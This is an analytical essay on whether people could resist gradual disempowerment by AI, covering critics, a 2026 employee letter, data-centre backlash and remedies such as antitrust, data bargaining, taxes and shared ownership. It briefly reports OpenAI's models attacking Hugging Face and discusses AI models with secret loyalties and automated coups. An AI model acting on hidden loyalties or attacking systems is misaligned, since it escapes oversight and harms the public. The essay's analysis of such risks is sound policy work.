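People can resist being replaced by AI while employers and governments still need them, by voting, protesting or refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this resistance could fail and people could permanently lose their influence. Some of their critics expect a danger this large to provoke enough opposition to change the outcome.

### Jedlička's critique

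Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences gives the most detailed version of this criticism. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and surveillance build up until society collapses. He objects that both describe people sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He finds only positive feedback in these scenarios, which amplifies a change, and no negative feedback, which counteracts it, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm.

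He attributes this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He thinks much depends on how people interpret a technology. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of lay-offs may matter more than whether AI caused it. A backlash over graduates' jobs could therefore begin before economists agree on what happened to those jobs.

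People also organise. Jedlička expects AI to create two opposing blocs, "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on the industry and people who have lost jobs or autonomy. He compares this with earlier revolts, including that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He concedes that such revolts often had only a brief direct effect, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Conflict could also start at home. In one study he cites, children became attached to robots within days, while other research suggests that people resist whatever seems to limit their freedom.

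Countries may also respond differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Early choices can also be hard to undo. The Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one railway gauge replace more than twenty others, and a decision about who may download AI models could have similarly lasting effects.

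His main proposal is to separate two events that people usually treat as one. The technological singularity is the arrival of AI that transforms the world. The "social singularity" is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting that arrival. Suppose voters become convinced that AI will take most jobs by 2035, and in 2030 they elect a government that bans larger models. The social singularity has then come first, and the technological one may never happen. To meet his definition, the reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or a delayed regulation would not qualify.

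Jedlička doesn't try to predict when this might happen, and cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds to explain why prediction is so difficult. In a crowd of 100 people, each person might join a protest only once a certain number of others have joined. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the second person instead needs two others, the protest stops at one person, even though the two crowds have almost identical opinions.

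Jedlička admits that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, and that societies that corrected earlier mistakes may have been partly lucky. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He makes a good case that people are more likely to resist losing power than to lose it smoothly, but their resistance could still fail.

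### Does disempowerment require collusion?

The economist Tyler Cowen is more confident that nobody will win outright. Responding to Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025), he pointed out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI. Yet societies rarely exploit such people, because their other members don't collude to do it. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans either, especially American systems with Chinese ones, and considers "checks and balances forever" more likely.

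Collusion would help anyone who wanted to disempower people, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it. Typists lost their jobs without any conspiracy, because each employer bought word processors to save money. The lone individual is also safe partly because he has the same rights as millions of people whom others need, and those millions could all lose their leverage together.

Cowen's point is stronger about force. A government that used machines to crush a revolt might face rival governments with their own machines, and some of them might help the rebels. This supports Jedlička's doubt that disempowerment would be global. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Differences between countries would then be a safeguard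 only if the more cautious countries could keep up.

### How the means of correction could weaken together

Kulveit and colleagues say in their summary that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and stop it, because pressure in the economy, culture or the state spreads to the other two. People might use the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion.

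They add that the links between these systems operate regardless of human values, and that similar temptations arise in each system. Companies want cheaper work, states want an advantage over rivals, and some people want fewer objections to their relationships with AI companions. A government that gains the power to restrict manipulative AI content also gains power over what its critics may say.

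Automation would weaken strikes, and AI surveillance would weaken protest. People might not see a reason to resist, since a booming economy could hide their loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI's autonomy and taxes on its revenue, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule cuts into profits, the more companies gain by evading it.

Jedlička is therefore wrong to say that they leave out negative feedback. They consider several kinds and argue that each would weaken. But much of their argument describes a late stage, when AI already does a large part of the work of employers and police. It doesn't show that people would fail to act earlier. If the links between systems really do transmit changes regardless of human values, they can also transmit a correction, from angry voters to legislators and from legislators to companies.

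A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose people's leverage L runs from 0 to 100. Each year AI takes away p points, and people win back some points by resisting, in proportion to the leverage they still have:

yearly change in leverage = k × L − p

If k is 0.05 and p is 3, people with 80 points of leverage win back 4 points a year and lose 3. People with 50 points win back only 2.5, so they fall further behind every year. The tipping point is p/k, or 60. People above it recover lost leverage, but below it the decline is irreversible unless something outside the model intervenes. If AI spreads faster and p rises to 4.5, the tipping point moves to 90, and people with 80 points start to lose leverage.

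Nobody has measured these quantities. But if the model is roughly right, Jedlička's precedents are about people above the tipping point, while Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about people below it. In their reply, they explain why resistance could come too late, but they don't show that it will. The pushback of 2026 offers some evidence about how quickly people react and what their leverage depends on.

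### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" that progress. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

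The signatories were not asking for an immediate slowdown, and they didn't all agree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Some people were cautious about signing at all. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub.

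The companies responded quickly. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

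The letter may not have caused any of this. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face a week earlier, which would have worried executives anyway. Several signatories were executives themselves, so the letter was not simply workers confronting their employers.

The employees still have unusually clear leverage. AI companies need their researchers, who are hard to replace and could leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do when the board dismissed Altman. The signatories made no such threat, but a chief executive who ignored so many of them would risk losing some of them.

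The researchers would lose this leverage once AI could do their work, as they were warning it might, because their employers would need them much less. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research suggests this could happen quickly. Former researchers could still speak as experts, but they would know less about what was happening inside the companies.

The letter is also the closest thing so far to Jedlička's social singularity, because the employees were reacting to something they expected. It doesn't yet meet his definition. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast", and a new Anthropic model led one of the main indexes by the end of that month.

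The signatories also asked the government for help, with less success. In late September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, but it is voluntary. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a *Guardian* article, reports that Trump wanted the companies to "self-police", although they were among those asking for binding rules. Nobody who wanted such rules had enough leverage over Trump to get them. The accord has no enforcement, and automation could weaken the ability of employees who might press a company to keep its word.

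### Data centres and voters

Opposition to data centres grew much faster than opposition to AI models. Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*, writes that few Americans had heard of a data centre two years earlier. By the summer of 2026, conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups were campaigning together against data centres. More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*.

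In those elections, voters approved nearly every restriction. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that 44 of 45 local measures passed, while The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* counts 40 of 41. Politicians had already begun competing to be stricter. Wisconsin's new governor, David Crowley, opposed a moratorium at first but supported one after his Republican opponent attacked his position.

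Texas Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but he later announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an automatic system was still issuing some permits when the advocacy group Public Citizen looked into it, and the state then shut the system down. Somebody noticed that the process had continued after the policy changed, and officials could still switch it off. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium.

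Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to turn economic power into political power, but AI companies mostly failed to do this in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In South Carolina, a Republican senator who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry lost her seat, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek also classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters", but this is little evidence of a backlash unless boosters were less common among the Republicans who won.

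AI's effect on the result is easy to exaggerate. Democrats did well across the country, and voters cared more about corruption and the cost of living than about AI. About three-quarters of voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed a new data centre in their community, but only about a quarter called the subject crucial to their vote for Congress. One election also can't show what decades of lobbying might achieve, especially on subjects that voters follow less closely.

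The opponents' leverage came from votes and from local control over land and permits, neither of which depends on anyone's job. A data centre built entirely by robots would still need land, electricity and usually water. This leverage could therefore outlast the employees' by many years, provided that governments honour elections and companies obey the permits. Even then, Morgan Stanley's analysts expect new rules to divide the country into areas that accept data centres and areas that don't, so companies could still build in the areas that accept them. A moratorium on construction also leaves existing data centres running.

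California's ban on dismissals decided by AI alone also depends on votes. Unions can campaign for such laws, but their money comes mainly from members' wages, so automation would weaken unions before it weakened voters.

Street protest has so far had much less leverage. About 400 people, some of them AI workers, marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco in July, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). They wanted every chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did. Pull the Plug, a British group that disrupts industry events, has about 300 members. PauseAI, a larger international movement, gained 681 volunteers in one week after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. These groups can attract attention and embarrass companies without withholding labour, but they are far too small to stop anything by refusing to cooperate.

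### What people noticed

The Conversation's article reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults in which 65% of respondents, and 52% of Republicans, opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Most of the reasons people gave were therefore about the data centres themselves rather than about losing influence to AI.

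The motive affects what would satisfy people, so it matters even if the result is a slower build-out, contrary to what Jedlička could reply. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. If companies paid for their own power plants and used less water, much of the opposition might disappear, while AI continued to replace workers and officials at the same rate.

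Data centres are easy to notice because they are large and noisy. People are much less likely to notice when a ministry lets software decide more of its cases, or when a company does not replace staff who retire. Kulveit and colleagues' warning that people may not recognise the harm in time applies better to these changes than to anything on the ballot in 2026.

Some changes would be hard to reverse even after people noticed them. Voters can impose a moratorium on data centres at the next election. But if hospitals had trained no radiologists for twenty years, voters could demand that human doctors check the scans, and few people would be left who could do it or teach others how.

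## Whether the old remedies would work

Voters who wanted to regain influence would probably start with existing remedies, such as competition law, privacy rights, unions and taxes. The renaming objection would gain support if these remedies still worked once employers and governments no longer needed most people, while the dependence argument would gain support if they stopped working because people were no longer needed.

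A remedy can fail because it acts on the wrong mechanism. A price cap, for example, does not replace lost wages. It can also fail because it needs people with leverage to keep enforcing it, and they have lost that leverage. Old remedies often fail against old problems too, so a failure supports the dependence argument only if labour's loss of value caused it.

### Competition law

AI Now wants governments to break up big technology companies and block harmful mergers. It cites the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia tried to buy. After regulators opposed the deal and it collapsed, Arm went public and did better than investors expected.

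A stronger measure is structural separation, which would stop a company that sells access to its AI model from also competing with the businesses that buy it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models how a company that does both can gain by giving its rivals worse access. Separation would remove that incentive, but also the savings from running both businesses together, so the paper treats it as a last resort. It estimates that ordinary antitrust cases take five to ten years, and favors rules on fair access that auditors can check as the company operates.

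Break-ups may not last either. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a loop in which a model with more users learns more from them, improves and attracts more users. The paper predicts that if a company learns from users more than about 1.5 times as fast as its data loses value, its parts will consolidate again after a break-up. The paper proposes requiring the leader to share user-feedback data with rivals, much as Judge Mehta ordered Google to share search data. The lead among frontier models changed often in 2026, so this loop probably isn't decisive yet.

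Regulators and courts can enforce competition law without help from striking workers, as long as the state remains stronger than the companies. Antitrust could therefore still limit the economic route to power concentration after most jobs had gone, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, which works through competition.

### Data rights and collective bargaining

Privacy law limits what companies and governments can know about people. It could make it harder for them to find the organisers of a protest, provided courts can also stop the government from collecting the data. But it gives individuals little bargaining power, because a company loses almost nothing when one person withholds her data.

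In June 2025, Vincent, Prewitt and Li proposed that people bargain collectively over data, in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They start from an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the gains go to whoever has the capital to exploit it. AI makes it easier to extract value from anything public. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", investors would pool their money under a few decision-makers.

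The proposal has five main parts:

1. Journalists, researchers, artists or members of a community pool the rights to their information and choose a trusted organisation to represent them.
2. They try to stop AI companies from training on the information without a deal.
3. Competition authorities confirm that this is legal. Otherwise, writers who jointly refused to sell might look like a cartel.
4. Researchers develop better ways to estimate how much a set of data improves a model, so that both sides can judge a fair price.
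5. The representatives negotiate payment, permitted uses and what the company must report, and release information cautiously.

Suppose the work of 10,000 reporters adds $50 million a year to a model's value to its owner. If one reporter withdraws, the owner loses almost nothing, because others covered the same events. If they all withdraw, the owner loses the full $50 million a year, so together they could ask for up to $5,000 each per year.

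Vincent and colleagues prefer this to relying on regulation, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. But their plan needs those same governments to grant an antitrust exemption. They also doubt that freely available models would be enough, since the best models may stay ahead and using any model profitably takes capital. This argument is better than the one against regulation, because a free model is of limited use to someone who can't afford the computers to run it.

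Withholding information from AI companies resembles a strike, and it works only while they need new information from people. The companies already hold an enormous amount of published writing, which nobody can take back in practice. People who supply new medical records or local news could keep their leverage longer than people who do routine office work, but sensors and AI researchers might eventually supply much of that information too.

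Workers' bargaining power depends even more directly on employers needing them. AI Now calls worker organising "the clearest path" to protecting people and institutions from AI-enabled capture. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a three-year contract that stopped studios from requiring them to use AI. To keep such terms after the contract ends, writers have to be able to threaten another strike. Workers who expect to lose their leverage might do better to bargain for something that lasts, such as company shares.

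### Taxes and basic income

Governments raise much of their money from wages. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives a formula for the most that a tax on labour could raise as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital receives 90%.

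Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose replacing the lost revenue with a tax on consumption. In their model, a 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, so it reaches rich people who have no wages. But a consumption tax would also fail if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more AI. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital, taking part of the growing stock each year. In a simple version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4% a year.

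A "token tax" would apply to the units of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only households' use at first, because taxing businesses' use would discourage production. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the token tax to stop mattering in the long run. They assume that AI software will become plentiful and that most income will go to the owners of computers and robots, so they favour taxing those owners. Korinek and Lockwood worry that this would discourage investment while people are still the main consumers. The two groups disagree mostly about efficiency, since both expect taxes on labour to fail if AI replaces workers.

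*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) collects several proposals, including a 10% surcharge on token charges, which Gabriel Weinberg of the search engine DuckDuckGo proposed, and a 3% levy on revenue from model use, which Amodei suggested. The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that such taxes would make foreign models more attractive and require a system for monitoring how people use AI. If he is right, a tax meant to reduce inequality would also make surveillance easier.

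These taxes could pay for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be to fund one worth 11% of GDP in the United States. If the government collected about 15% of the income from AI capital, AI would have to be roughly 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks machines can do. At 33%, the figure would fall to 3.2. By the paper's formula, collecting all of it through nationalisation would lower the figure only to about 1.6, even if nationalisation did not raise costs. Nayebi presents these figures as a test of policies, not a forecast.

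In the same model, antitrust and redistribution conflict. Competition leaves the government less profit to tax because it passes some of a monopoly's profits to customers through lower prices. A government that funded everyone's income by taxing AI profits would therefore have a reason to protect the companies it was supposed to restrain.

A basic income would protect people from poverty without restoring their leverage. Legislators would have to keep raising it as the economy grew, and Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against that. If average income starts at $60,000 and grows with the economy at 10% a year, a fixed payment of $12,000 falls from 20% of average income to about 3% in twenty years. Voters could prevent this even without the power to strike, but only if politicians still feared losing elections.

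### Owning part of the machines

Shared ownership affects who receives the profits and, if the shares carry votes, who controls the companies. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds, "windfall clauses" in which AI companies promise to share exceptional profits, and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone shares in AI companies. Unlike a fixed payment, shares become more valuable if AI does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that companies would pay in shares instead of cash.

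Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate universal basic capital. Russia's privatisation in the early 1990s suggests why. The government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, but many poor people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and investors gained control of valuable companies.

A public fund avoids this problem but may make the government less dependent on taxpayers. Nayebi cites Singapore and Abu Dhabi as governments that get money from ownership as well as taxes. Abu Dhabi is also a monarchy with oil, and a ruler who controlled a large fund of AI shares could be just as independent, even if the public legally owned the fund. Shares owned by individuals are safer in this respect because the government still has to tax someone.

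People can keep either kind of ownership after their labour loses its value, but only while courts uphold it. In the most extreme scenario that Growiec and colleagues consider, AI takes all physical capital and decides how much income people receive, so redistribution policies become irrelevant.

Another approach is to keep people needed. Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxes that encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, but Korinek and Lockwood report that such taxes stop working once labour has lost most of its value. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also call for AI that makes people more productive, partly because they argue that institutional remedies alone would not be stable. Keeping people needed directly addresses the cause that the dependence argument identifies, but it may only delay the problem, because companies would have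 a growing reason to evade the tax or move abroad.

### Remedies designed for AI

Some newer proposals would rebuild protections that soldiers and officials now provide. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing AI models for secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty appears to work normally while serving one person or a small group, and it could help build its successors and give them the same loyalty. Auditors would test the model's behaviour and examine how its developers trained it, and better security would make tampering harder.

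An audit can work even if nobody is able to strike, but it requires auditors whom the company's head can't dismiss and models good enough to help them find well-hidden loyalties in AI systems. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders may struggle to detect such loyalties if one company is far ahead. The head of that company could also cancel the security measures.

AI systems trained to follow the law instead of an individual's orders could refuse illegal orders, as human officials can. If a president told an automated election office to cancel a vote, every system in it could refuse at once. But a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law, and one who controlled the developer could retrain the systems. Obeying the law can also do harm. After 1850, American law required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and some people broke the law to protect them.

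Widening access to AI is meant to narrow differences in ability. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best models widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Legislators could then check a company's claims about its AI without relying on that company. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies other than the United States. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes publicly owned AI infrastructure and oversight bodies that can demand evidence.

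The same paper proposes sunset clauses, under which an AI system's authority to make decisions ends on a fixed date. These clauses could be especially useful to people with little leverage. Normally somebody has to organise enough support to take the authority away, but under a sunset clause the people who want to keep it have to win support for renewing it.

Limits on automated military command matter most if a small force is enough for a coup. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of such a force: official orders to obey one leader, secret loyalties, and hacking. A country could require several institutions to approve the use of force at home, buy systems from different suppliers so that one secret loyalty or hack could not affect them all, and keep enough human soldiers to resist a coup. None of these safeguards requires citizens to be useful as workers. But a government that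 feared losing a war might remove the limits because they slowed its forces, and the officials who had to approve an order might all owe their jobs to the same leader.

### Spread control or centralise it?

Many measures that spread control over AI also spread the ability to do harm with it. Suppose each developer of a very capable model has a 2% chance a year of letting someone use it for a major attack. With ten independent developers, the yearly chance that at least one lets this happen is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Competition could also make each developer more careless, because a company that stops to test its model may lose customers.

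People who want a single controlled project argue that it could take its time over safety and keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could have these benefits, and adds that great-power war would no longer be a danger if one country held all the power.

But if there were only one project, a single bad leader could use it to seize power, and no other developer would have comparable AI to resist with. If there were ten developers, the other nine could help contain the damage from one. 80,000 Hours also warns that competition to control a dominant project would make powerful people more willing to take risks. Closer government supervision could prevent a company's executives from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

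Centralising is easiest to justify for abilities that could help someone kill millions before anyone could respond, such as designing a pathogen, and much harder to justify for models that help people write, argue or check a budget. *The Inference Bottleneck* accepts restricted access as a legitimate safety measure, but argues that regulators should distinguish it from a company's attempt to harm competitors. Drago and Laine propose investing in defences that do not require central control, which would make wider access safer.

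Competition law creates a similar conflict. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust investigation may deter leading companies from cooperating on safety. An agreement to delay dangerous models could look like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply, and it could be one even if it also improved safety. Regulators could approve narrow safety agreements in advance, but they would need enough expertise to notice if the companies were also protecting their profits.

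While people still have leverage, it makes sense to use it first on measures that are hard to pass but can last without it, such as individual shares and limits on military command. In the table, "labour leverage" means the power to withhold work. Most of the table's positive answers assume that elections and courts still function.

| Remedy | Mechanism it acts on | Still works without labour leverage? | Side effects on other AI risks |
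|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust and structural separation | Market power | Yes, if the state is stronger than the companies | May increase racing and deter joint safety work |
| Data rights | What companies and governments know about people | Yes, if courts can restrain the state | Makes manipulation harder, but also monitoring for misuse |
| Collective bargaining over work | Employers' need for workers | No | May delay unsafe uses of AI, but gives employers a reason to automate |
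| Collective bargaining over data | AI companies' need for new information | Only while they need it | Could improve records of training data and provide unseen data for safety tests |
| Taxes and basic income | Who has money to spend | Yes, while votes count | Token taxes may require monitoring; governments may protect AI profits |
| Public investment fund | Who receives profits and controls companies | Partly; it could free rulers from needing taxpayers | Gives the state a stake in rapid AI growth |
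| Individual shares in AI companies | Who receives profits | Yes, while courts uphold ownership | Gives voters a stake in rapid AI growth |
| Taxes that favour technology that helps workers | Employers' need for workers | No, once labour has little value | May slow automation, but could favour less cautious countries |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Hidden control of AI systems | Yes, if auditors are independent | Also helps to find misaligned AI |
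| AI trained to follow the law | Obedience to rulers and executives | Yes, until someone changes the law or the training | Also prevents some criminal misuse |
| Wide access to the best models | Gaps in ability between groups | Yes, if people can afford to use them | May increase misuse and racing, but helps defenders |
| Limits on automated military command | Control of force | Yes, if several institutions enforce them | Reduces accidents, but could be a disadvantage in war |
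| Single controlled project | Competition between developers | Yes, but it concentrates power | May reduce misuse and racing once it is in control; competition to control it may be dangerous |
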